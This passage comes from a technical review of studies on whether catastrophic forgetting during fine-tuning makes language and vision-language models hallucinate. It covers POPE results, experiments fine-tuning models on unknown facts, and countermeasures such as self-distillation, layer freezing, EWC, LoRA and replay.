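In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used POPE to check whether continual training causes hallucination. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on seven image datasets one after another, and compared SFT with three kinds of reinforcement learning (GRPO, RLOO and ReMax). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. They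 also trained one model by SFT on all seven datasets mixed together.

They ran POPE twice on each finished model, once prompting it to reason before answering and once prompting it to answer directly. The table shows accuracy in per cent and, where the study reports it, forgetting in points on the seven datasets.

| Training | Forgetting | POPE, reasoning first | POPE, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
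| None (original model) | – | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| SFT, one dataset after another | 10.4 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| SFT, all datasets mixed | – | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| GRPO | 2.3 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| RLOO | 2.1 | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| ReMax | 3.8 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| GRPO without its penalty | – | 74.2 | 87.6 |

The first column of POPE scores gives some support for a link. Sequential SFT caused the most forgetting, and the model trained this way scored 5.2 points lower on POPE when it reasoned before answering. Mixing the datasets reduced the drop to 1.7 points. GRPO and RLOO caused little forgetting, and their POPE scores rose slightly.

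With direct answers, most of the pattern disappears, and a model can evidently forget a good deal without becoming much worse at saying which objects are in a picture. The model trained by sequential SFT lost only 0.7 points on POPE, but it lost 8.8 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and 9.9 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. With mixed SFT, the POPE score rose by 2.3 points while the MMLU-Pro score fell by 7.1. ReMax caused more forgetting than the other two kinds of reinforcement learning but had the best POPE score of the three.

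The last row is the most puzzling. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, which is much like self-distillation. Without the penalty, average accuracy on the seven datasets hardly changed (59.5% instead of 60.0%). But POPE accuracy fell to 74.2% when the model reasoned first, and rose to 87.6% when it answered directly. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model could still answer most of the questions correctly, but reasoning first led to more wrong answers. Lai and colleagues call this notable hallucination. It suggests that such a penalty may prevent some hallucinations even when it has little effect on forgetting. However, the training was unstable, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times.

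They also ran the experiment on the newer Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. After sequential SFT, its POPE accuracy fell by 5.5 points in the random setting, 0.7 in the popular setting and 5.6 in the adversarial setting. GRPO improved accuracy in all three by 0.9 to 2.1 points. If fine-tuning had mainly made the model assume that objects that often appear together are both present, accuracy should have fallen least in the random setting, but it fell least in the popular setting.

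The study provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning as a countermeasure. Lai and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. They also used a step size ten times as large for SFT as for reinforcement learning, which could explain part of the difference in both forgetting and hallucination. They tested replay, the standard countermeasure, on a smaller model and a shorter sequence, where it reduced forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but they report no POPE score for it.

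### Learning to solve jigsaw puzzles

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it uses a single new task. Zhang, Dong and colleagues cut each photograph into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order. The original models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles. After training, the models in the table below solved between 53% and 84%.

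The researchers trained versions of the model on different data. One was trained only on the answers. Another was also trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o, which had been given the solutions. For a third, they briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, collected the reasoning it produced, and paired that with the correct answers. They then tested the models on RefCOCO (finding an object from a description), GQA (general questions about images) and POPE. All scores are percentages.

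| Training | RefCOCO, 3B | GQA, 3B | POPE, 3B | RefCOCO, 7B | GQA, 7B | POPE, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8 | 60.1 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 60.4 | 86.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.4 | 59.5 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 86.0 |
| SFT on answers only | 6.1 | 54.7 | 85.9 | 32.9 | 21.7 | 16.3 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 74.2 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 84.5 | 54.7 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 56.7 | 84.9 |

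The last two rows come closest to a controlled test. Both versions trained for 4,100 steps on the same task, and both learned to reason before answering. When trained on its own reasoning, the smaller model kept far more of its ability to find objects, and its POPE score rose by 1.3 points instead of falling by 17.5. The larger model lost 1.3 points instead of 12.1. The change in training data that reduced forgetting therefore also reduced measured hallucination.

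Forgetting may not be the only cause of hallucination. Training on GPT-4o's notes could also teach a model to describe evidence it cannot detect, because GPT-4o had the solution when it wrote them and was prompted to describe visual cues such as edges and textures.

Training on answers alone gave results that fit the proposal poorly. The 3B model's score for finding objects fell from 88.8% to 6.1%, but its POPE score fell by only one point. At least part of that drop in finding objects came from a change in answer format, since the model often replied with a list of numbers instead of the expected coordinates and label. But the GQA score also fell by 5.4 points, again with almost no change in POPE.

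The 7B model most likely scored only 16.3% on POPE because it had stopped giving answers in a form that the test could mark, rather than because it hallucinated so much. Random guessing would score about 50% on POPE, and the same model scored zero on MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 62.8%.

A further drawback of POPE in all of these experiments is that it tests something the model could do before fine-tuning, such as saying whether a picture contains a dog. A genuine drop in that ability is forgetting by definition, as in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. The useful comparison is therefore between POPE scores and the loss of other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that POPE scores and other abilities fell together after training on GPT-4o's reasoning but diverged after the 3B model was trained on answers alone.

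### Fine-tuning that reduces hallucination

Further training can also reduce hallucination, depending on what it teaches. *Beyond Task Performance* compared IDEFICS, a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model, before and after instruction tuning that updated all its weights, including those of the language model. The tuned version mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image, as measured by CHAIR. The study also found that putting more than four worked examples in a prompt increased hallucination. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so this increase cannot involve catastrophic forgetting.

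*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO reduced POPE accuracy below that of the original model, even though RefCOCO is a dataset for locating objects in images. Adding a second loss that supervises individual image patches raised POPE accuracy instead. This loss directly trains the connection between words and parts of the image, so the gain can't be attributed to reduced forgetting alone.

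Most research on continual learning has not measured hallucination. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for VLMs*, name three core failures of continually trained vision-language models: image and text features drift apart, training on new tasks overwrites shared components, and the model gets worse at tasks it was never trained on. Hallucination is not on the list, although any of the three could plausibly lead to it.

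In *MCITlib*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared eight continual-training methods on the same LLaVA model. They did not report a hallucination score either, and they acknowledge that their metrics focus mainly on benchmark accuracy. Across their sequence of six datasets, the average loss on earlier tasks ranged from 18.8 points with ordinary low-rank adapters to 0.15 with a method called ModalPrompt. ModalPrompt had less to forget, which partly explains its small loss, since it averaged only 53% just after training on each task, compared with 77% for ordinary adapters. Running POPE and CHAIR on these models after each dataset would test the proposed link across a wide range of forgetting. The ModalPrompt results would help show whether models hallucinate less because they keep old abilities or merely because training changes them less.

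## Does learning new facts make a language model hallucinate about old ones?

Fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know makes it give wrong answers to some questions it used to answer correctly. Fine-tuning on facts it already knows causes far fewer of these errors. Several teams have found this. Their experiments are easier to interpret than those with POPE because each question tests one fact and the researchers check beforehand whether the model knows it. How strongly the finding supports a link between hallucination and forgetting depends partly on the definition of hallucination.

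### Finding out which facts a model knows

A single wrong answer does not show that a model lacks a fact, since a slightly different prompt might have produced the right one. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore ask each question many times, using a procedure they call SliCK. They build ten prompts per question, each with four randomly chosen examples of other questions and their answers. For each prompt, they record one greedy answer, made by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, made by picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. They use the 170 answers to sort the fact into one of four categories.

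| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct |

Lucky guesses can put facts in the wrong category. A model that always answers "English" when asked the language of an unfamiliar book will be right about many books, and those facts may count as HighlyKnown even though the model never stored them.

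### Errors increase as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions generated from Wikidata. They kept the training sets the same size and varied the share of Unknown facts. They tested the models on questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data, so a fall in accuracy meant that a model had become worse at giving answers it had learned before fine-tuning.

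The model learned Unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so their effect depended heavily on the length of training. With early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate validation set is highest, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts from the training data made little difference. After 50 epochs, the model had learned many of the Unknown facts and its accuracy was clearly lower. Accuracy was lowest for the training sets with the most Unknown facts. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but 55.8% after 50 epochs.

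To separate the effects of the two kinds of training fact, the researchers fitted a linear model:

accuracy = β₀ + β_K (N_K / N) + β_U (N_U / N).

N is the size of the training set, and N_K and N_U are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. The fitted β_K was positive and β_U was negative, so answers to other questions tended to get slightly better as the model learned known facts and slightly worse as it learned Unknown ones. Learning Unknown facts also worsened answers to kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

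Early stopping avoids most of this damage because the model never learns most of the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them.

### The two stages of fine-tuning

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the openly available models Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). This replication is not fully independent, since Zorik Gekhman is an author of both papers.

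They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and left out the two categories in between. The questions asked which country a place is in, what a country's or state's capital is, and which language or country a creative work comes from. They measured forgetting on held-out known facts, a separate set of HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. They used accuracy on the known training facts to check whether the model had learned the answer format, and accuracy on the Unknown facts to check whether it had learned anything new.

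In the first one or two epochs, the smallest model learned the format. It answered nearly all the known training questions correctly, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had learned nearly all the new facts it would learn.

A second version of the model, trained only on the known facts, showed no such fall. The table gives the final accuracy of both versions in per cent.

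| Training data | Known facts in training | Unknown facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and Unknown | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known only | 99.9 | – | 95.8 |

Without this control, the fall might have been a result of fine-tuning in general, since many epochs of short questions and answers could have harmed the model's recall whatever the facts were. But the known-only version learned the same format and kept its old facts, so the Unknown facts must account for most of the difference. The known-only version is also a better baseline than the peak for estimating the damage. Compared with it, training on the Unknown facts lowered the score by 17.8 points. The remaining 4.2% of errors on held-out facts occurred without any new facts in training.

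The larger models behaved similarly. Their accuracy on held-out known facts ended at about 85–86% with the mixed data and 95–97% with known facts only. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% with the mixed data and to about 60% with known facts only.

Training on known facts alone can also lower accuracy, however. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model correctly answered about 15–17% of questions on WeaklyKnown facts. That fell to 4–5% after training on known facts only, and to about 14% after training on the mixed data. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. The control therefore shows that new facts damage firmly held knowledge, but that accuracy on weakly known facts can fall even without them.

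### Is it the newness of the facts that does the damage?

Training also changes the two versions by different amounts. A model already gives known facts a high probability, so they produce little loss and only small updates to the weights, while unknown facts produce larger updates. The control alone therefore can't show whether the model gets worse on old facts because the training facts are new or because the weights move further. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million facts about random identifiers. It learned them all and lost at most four points on held-out facts, so learning a lot of new material is evidently not enough to cause serious forgetting.

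Lucky guesses could also explain some of the drop in accuracy, because questions about languages and countries have few plausible answers. Suppose a model guesses that every unfamiliar book was written in English. Books written in English may then count as HighlyKnown, and those in French and Turkish as Unknown. Fine-tuning on the Unknown set would teach the model to guess English less often, so its accuracy on the held-out English books would fall even though it had never stored anything about them.

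Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. Using invented people makes lucky guesses much less of a problem. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people by continuing its pretraining, so they controlled which facts were known. They then fine-tuned it on questions about known people. For other versions, they replaced the questions about one kind of fact, such as degree subjects, with questions about people the model had never encountered. They tested every version on people who were in the continued pretraining but not in the fine-tuning.

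Accuracy on the replaced kind of fact fell by more than half compared with the version trained only on known people. It fell less for the other three kinds of fact and for real questions from EntityQuestions. The researchers replaced known facts instead of removing them, so the size of the training set can't explain the difference.

Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts matters less than whether the training data includes familiar facts of the same kind. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced a small fraction of the degree subjects with new ones and kept the rest, but it fell sharply when they used the same new facts and removed all the known degree subjects. The linear model of Gekhman and colleagues cannot capture this effect because it counts only how many known and Unknown facts a model has learned.

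### Hallucination can come before forgetting

Experiments that begin with fine-tuning can't show whether a model hallucinated before it forgot anything. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and tracked what the models learned. The training data were biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The standard model had 44 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary.

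The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was, for instance what fraction of people were born in Shanghai, but not who was born there. Their performance then stayed level while they developed an internal mechanism for looking up a person by name. Finally, they learned facts about individuals.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. For these people, a well-calibrated model would give each possible answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. Suppose there are four equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. A model that picks one at random and gives it 0.97, with 0.01 for each of the others, has an average loss of about 3.46, because it is confidently wrong three times out of four. The researchers call this overconfidence hallucination,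 and it appeared when the models first acquired knowledge about individuals. The models had not forgotten the people in this test, since they had never learned about them.

The models began forgetting later, when the researchers fine-tuned them on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, and it fell further when there were more new people. Replaying some of the original biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. As in Kaplan and colleagues' control, fine-tuning on familiar people did not cause this damage.

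In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, old facts faded as the model learned new ones, but in this one, the model lost most of its old facts before it had learned much about the new people. The researchers attribute this early loss to the model's overconfidence. Correcting its confident wrong predictions about new people took many training steps, and those steps damaged the old facts it had stored. If they are right, hallucination contributes to forgetting here, whereas the usual proposal is that forgetting causes hallucination. But the study used small models and invented data, so it is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots.

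### Does the definition assume the link?

Kaplan and colleagues cite Zucchet and colleagues' study among the sources for their definition of hallucination, but the two definitions are very different. Zucchet and colleagues mean confident errors about people the model has never encountered, whereas Kaplan and colleagues write that, in their setting, "a previously known fact the model can no longer produce *is* a hallucination".

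With that definition, forgetting and hallucination are correlated because they are the same measurement. If 22 of 100 held-out known facts now get wrong answers, both rates are 22%, and any method that lowers one must lower the other. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their measure also counts recall failures as forgetting.

The definition leaves open whether fine-tuning damages a model's knowledge of old facts, and whether the new facts or the fine-tuning itself would be responsible. The experiments answer both questions. A further question is whether a model that has lost a fact could decline to answer instead of stating a falsehood.

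#### Could the models have declined?

The training data gave an answer to every question, including those about Unknown facts, so it contained no examples of declining to answer. When Gekhman and colleagues checked, their ordinary model answered 100% of the test questions.

They then replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The new model declined some of the test questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 61.8% both with early stopping and after long training. This change taught the model to decline, but it also removed the new facts that would have damaged its old knowledge. A better test would teach new facts alongside separate examples of declining, to see whether the model declines when asked about facts it has lost.

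A model can also become less likely to decline questions while retaining the facts it knew. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adapters to teach new facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as a chatbot. Before this fine-tuning, it declined 3,189 of 21,036 questions (about 15%). After they taught it one new fact, it declined only 758, yet just five of its 2,732 HighlyKnown facts had become Unknown. When they trained it on ten known facts along with the new one, it declined no questions. The model already knew ten of those eleven facts, so practice at giving direct answers probably mattered more than new knowledge.

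The study also recorded the answers that replaced the lost facts. Training on 500 new facts, each accompanied by one known fact, turned 802 HighlyKnown facts Unknown. In 23% of these cases, the model gave an answer that belonged to one of the new facts. After training on just ten new facts, the model began to repeat a few answers. The most common was "Alençon", the name of a French town, which appeared 9,393 times when the researchers asked each question ten times. Without added examples, training on these ten facts lowered the SliCK category of 24.5% of the test facts, a slightly larger share than training on 3,000 new facts did. The model probably learned to repeat "Alençon" across thousands of questions, and may not have lost thousands of separate facts.

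Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on a question-answering dataset, after which it was much more likely to answer unanswerable questions instead of declining. A simple classifier could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones using the fine-tuned model's internal activations, even when it had been trained on the original model's. About 60 steps of further training restored much of the model's tendency to decline, so the fine-tuned model seems to have kept the information it needed to do so. This may not apply to forgotten facts, because a question that was always unanswerable may produce different activations from one whose answer the model has forgotten.

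#### Counting false claims directly

Researchers can avoid the circular definition by counting all the false claims a model makes, regardless of what it knew before. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know*, using real training data made up of 3,468 conversation openings with human-written answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original answers and, separately, on versions with unfamiliar claims removed. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

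One version left out claims that the model gave a low probability. For the other, the researchers asked the model five questions about each claim, with two attempts at each question, and removed claims that it could not recall consistently. If too little of an answer was left, they could replace it with a refusal.

| Training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
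|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The third model made far fewer false claims, but it refused to write about half of the people and made only half as many supported claims. Refusals can't explain the second model's improvement. It refused no more often than the first and made almost as many supported claims, but its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100.

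Unfamiliar facts in the training data therefore increase hallucination even when hallucination is defined without reference to what the model had learned earlier. But Becker and colleagues did not test whether the model could give the correct details before fine-tuning. Some of the extra false claims may replace facts it had lost, and others may be guesses about people it had learned little about.

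## Do methods against forgetting reduce hallucination in language models?

Some methods against forgetting also reduce hallucination. Self-distillation prevents most of the errors that fine-tuning on new facts causes, and the model still learns the new facts. Freezing most of the model prevents them too, but then it learns almost nothing new. Several other standard methods, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), help only a little. Researchers have tested these methods far more often for forgetting than for hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues ran the most direct test, but they count only forgotten facts as hallucinations.

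### Freezing part of the model

Models such as Qwen and Llama alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Earlier research suggested that the two contribute differently to storing facts and learning tasks, so Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind at a time and froze the other. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the same mix of known and unknown facts as before. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

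| Layers trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on held-out facts 15 points higher than training every layer. The model learned the answer format but only 1% of the new facts. This method may suit a developer who wants to change a model's style and doesn't need it to learn the facts in the training data. It does not add knowledge safely, and leaving the unknown facts out of the training data protected the old ones slightly better.

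Kaplan and colleagues also trained smaller parts of the model. Each feed-forward layer contains three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. When they trained only the down matrices, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 91.8%. When they trained the gate and up matrices, it learned 24.2% and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%. The researchers conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights it uses to learn them.

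The pattern has exceptions. When trained only on the query matrix in each attention layer, the model learned 0.6% of the new facts, yet its held-out accuracy was 90.1%, lower than with the down matrices. It also did worse on the known training facts, so it had probably not fully learned the answer format.

The choice of layers may not carry over to other models either. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, and only training a single attention matrix per layer prevented it.

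### Self-distillation

For self-distillation, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the answer format. They froze a copy of this model, called the teacher, and continued training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together. The student's loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ; θ₁),

where θ stands for the student's weights and θ₁ for the teacher's weights after that one epoch. L_task is the usual next-token loss. L_distill is low when the student's output probabilities stay close to the teacher's. The number λ sets the strength of this second term, and Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1.

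For a single token position, the distillation loss is

L_distill = τ² Σᵥ pᵥ ln(pᵥ / qᵥ).

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and pᵥ and qᵥ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token, adjusted by a "temperature" τ. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Kaplan and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, giving the most probable tokens more weight. For longer answers, the loss is the average over all token positions.

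Suppose a training question asks which country an obscure village is in, and the correct answer is Greece. For simplicity, the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher hasn't learned where the village is and gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Greece 0.3 and Spain 0.1. The table shows the loss for three possible versions of the student.

| Student | Italy | Greece | Spain | Task loss | Distillation loss | Total |
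|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Prefers Greece | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain of Greece | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.70 | 1.72 |

Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022 for the teacher, and 0.196, 0.783 and 0.022 for the student that gives Greece the highest probability. The divergence is 0.783 × ln(0.783/0.196) + 0.196 × ln(0.196/0.783), or about 0.81. Spain adds nothing because both models give it the same probability. Multiplying by τ², which is 0.25, gives 0.20.

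This student has the lowest total loss of the three. It has learned the new fact, since "Greece" is now its most probable answer, but it still gives "Italy" a substantial probability. Ordinary SFT uses only the task loss, so it would keep raising the probability of "Greece" towards 1.

With self-distillation, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, almost as many as with ordinary SFT (94.6%). Its accuracy on held-out known facts fell 2 points from a peak of about 93%, to 90.8%, compared with a 15-point fall to 78.0% with ordinary SFT. Some damage remained, since the model trained only on known facts did 5 points better.

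The larger models also benefited, with held-out accuracy ending at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without it. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts ended at about 58% instead of 43%, but self-distillation did not help with WeaklyKnown facts.

With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.1 or 0.5), the model learned new facts faster but forgot more old ones, and with a stronger one (λ = 1.5), it forgot less but needed many more epochs to learn. This gradual trade-off suggests that the penalty, and not just the extra epoch of training on known facts, protects the old facts. Using a copy frozen before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy, possibly because that copy had not learned the answer format. Copies frozen after more than one epoch protected the old facts less well.

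The gain of almost 13 points counts as a reduction in both forgetting and hallucination by Kaplan and colleagues' definition. It shows that a developer can prevent many of these errors while still teaching the model new facts. We can't tell from this result whether self-distillation also reduces other false claims, such as invented birthdays for people the model never learned about.

### Methods that act on the weights

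Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with four methods that constrain the weights instead of the outputs. One penalises the squared distance between the current weights and an earlier copy. Another, EWC, needs data from the old task to estimate which weights matter. The researchers didn't have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of the known training facts. The other two methods are low-rank adapters (LoRA) and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best version of each method.

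| Method | Held-out known facts | Unknown facts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Every weight-based method kept some facts that ordinary SFT lost, but the best gained only about 5 points, compared with 13 for self-distillation. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a weight penalty restrains harmless changes as much as harmful ones.

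These weak results are not evidence against a shared cause, because the methods largely failed to prevent the forgetting itself. A method that preserved the old facts but left the number of hallucinations unchanged would be such evidence, but this experiment could not reveal one because it uses a single score for both. The results do show that an established countermeasure will not always protect a model's facts. It therefore makes sense to check that EWC or LoRA reduces forgetting in a given setting before relying on it to reduce hallucination.

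The comparison also put some methods at a disadvantage. EWC had to use substitute data, and weight decay is a doubtful test of the proposal because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values.

### A test with ordinary instructions

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of thousands of short factual questions, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions paired with responses. They used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to pick out the examples that contained facts, then turned those facts into short questions. They set aside 1,000 questions and scored each model on the 229 whose answers counted as HighlyKnown before fine-tuning.

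They also checked whether the models had become better at following instructions. For 200 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the Llama model compared each model's response with a reference response. The first column of figures gives the share of responses it rated better than the reference, with ties counting as half.

| Training | Responses preferred (%) | Final accuracy on facts (%) | Change from original model (points) | Change from peak (points) |
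|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 | −2.6 | −7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | +3.1 | −1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | +4.3 | −0.9 |

Both countermeasures had better factual accuracy than ordinary SFT. Self-distillation achieved this without making the responses worse, whereas training only the attention layers gave up some of the improvement. Self-distillation scored 1.8 points higher than SFT on responses, but this difference is too small to mean much, because the original model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across repeated tests.

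The differences in factual accuracy are small in absolute terms. The model trained with self-distillation answered 13 more of the 229 questions correctly than the one trained with ordinary SFT, which answered only about six fewer correctly than the original model. The larger drop of 7.4 points is measured from ordinary SFT's peak of 86.9%, reached after three epochs, before accuracy fell to 80.3% in the fourth. Stopping ordinary SFT after the third epoch would have preserved the facts as well as either countermeasure did, though the model might not yet have given its best responses.

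Model size is another limit. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation on short questions in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but their Alpaca results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some current models are hundreds of times larger. On the short questions, new facts did less damage in the two larger models than in the smallest one. The problem may shrink as models grow, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

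### On-policy self-distillation and TruthfulQA

SDFT, a related method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), has been tested for truthfulness in a way that doesn't depend on which facts the model knew before. The student model answers a question. The teacher is a version of the same model whose prompt also contains an example of a good answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call this training "on-policy" because the model learns from text it has written itself.

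In Kaplan and colleagues' method, the student learns from fixed answers in the training data, and a frozen teacher limits how much the student's outputs can change. In SDFT, the student instead learns the new skill from the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, software tool use and medical questions. They then ran six general benchmarks. TruthfulQA, the closest of the six to a hallucination test, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Another, MMLU, tests academic knowledge.

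They compared SDFT with ordinary SFT and two variants of it. DFT reweights the training examples so that they act more like text the model wrote itself. Re-invocation adds a second stage after SFT that trains the model towards the original model's outputs on general prompts. The table gives the scores in per cent after training on each skill.

| Training | TruthfulQA, chemistry | TruthfulQA, tools | TruthfulQA, medicine | MMLU, chemistry | MMLU, tools | MMLU, medicine |
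|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 37.5 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| DFT | 38.8 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| SFT, then re-invocation | 45.2 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| SDFT | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Ordinary SFT lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8 to 11 points, while SDFT lowered it by no more than 1.4. SDFT also taught the new skills better, so its smaller drop was not merely the result of learning less. The method that best preserved the model's general abilities also best preserved its truthfulness, as the proposal predicts.

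The MMLU scores complicate that reading. After SFT on tool use, the model lost 10.4 points on TruthfulQA but only 1.5 on MMLU. After DFT on medical questions, TruthfulQA fell by 7.8 points, while no other benchmark fell by more than 1.2. Truthfulness can evidently decline with little other sign of forgetting. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's tendency to favour accurate answers over popular ones. That would be catastrophic forgetting in the broad sense, but not factual forgetting. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU may also miss some lost facts, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

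In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. After SDFT, all of its answers contained some correct information and no false statements, compared with 95% after SFT. This result shows a small reduction in false claims about new facts, but it doesn't measure false claims about old ones.

SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT and 2.5 times as much computation. It also depends on the teacher's ability to learn from the example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak at this, and it learned chemistry less well from SDFT than from SFT. Kaplan and colleagues' method worked in an even smaller model, probably because the teacher in their method doesn't need to learn from an example in its prompt.

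### Replay, tested only against forgetting

Studies of replay have mostly measured what models forget, not what they output instead. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar trivia facts until it answered every question correctly. They then trained it on a second set of unfamiliar facts and tested it again on the first. They did this with three different second sets.

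Without any countermeasure, accuracy on the first set fell to an average of 38%. With 10% of the first set replayed during the later training, accuracy was 58%. With general text of the kind found in pretraining data mixed in instead, it was about 90%. This text contained almost none of the facts in question, so replay does not have to repeat facts to protect them.

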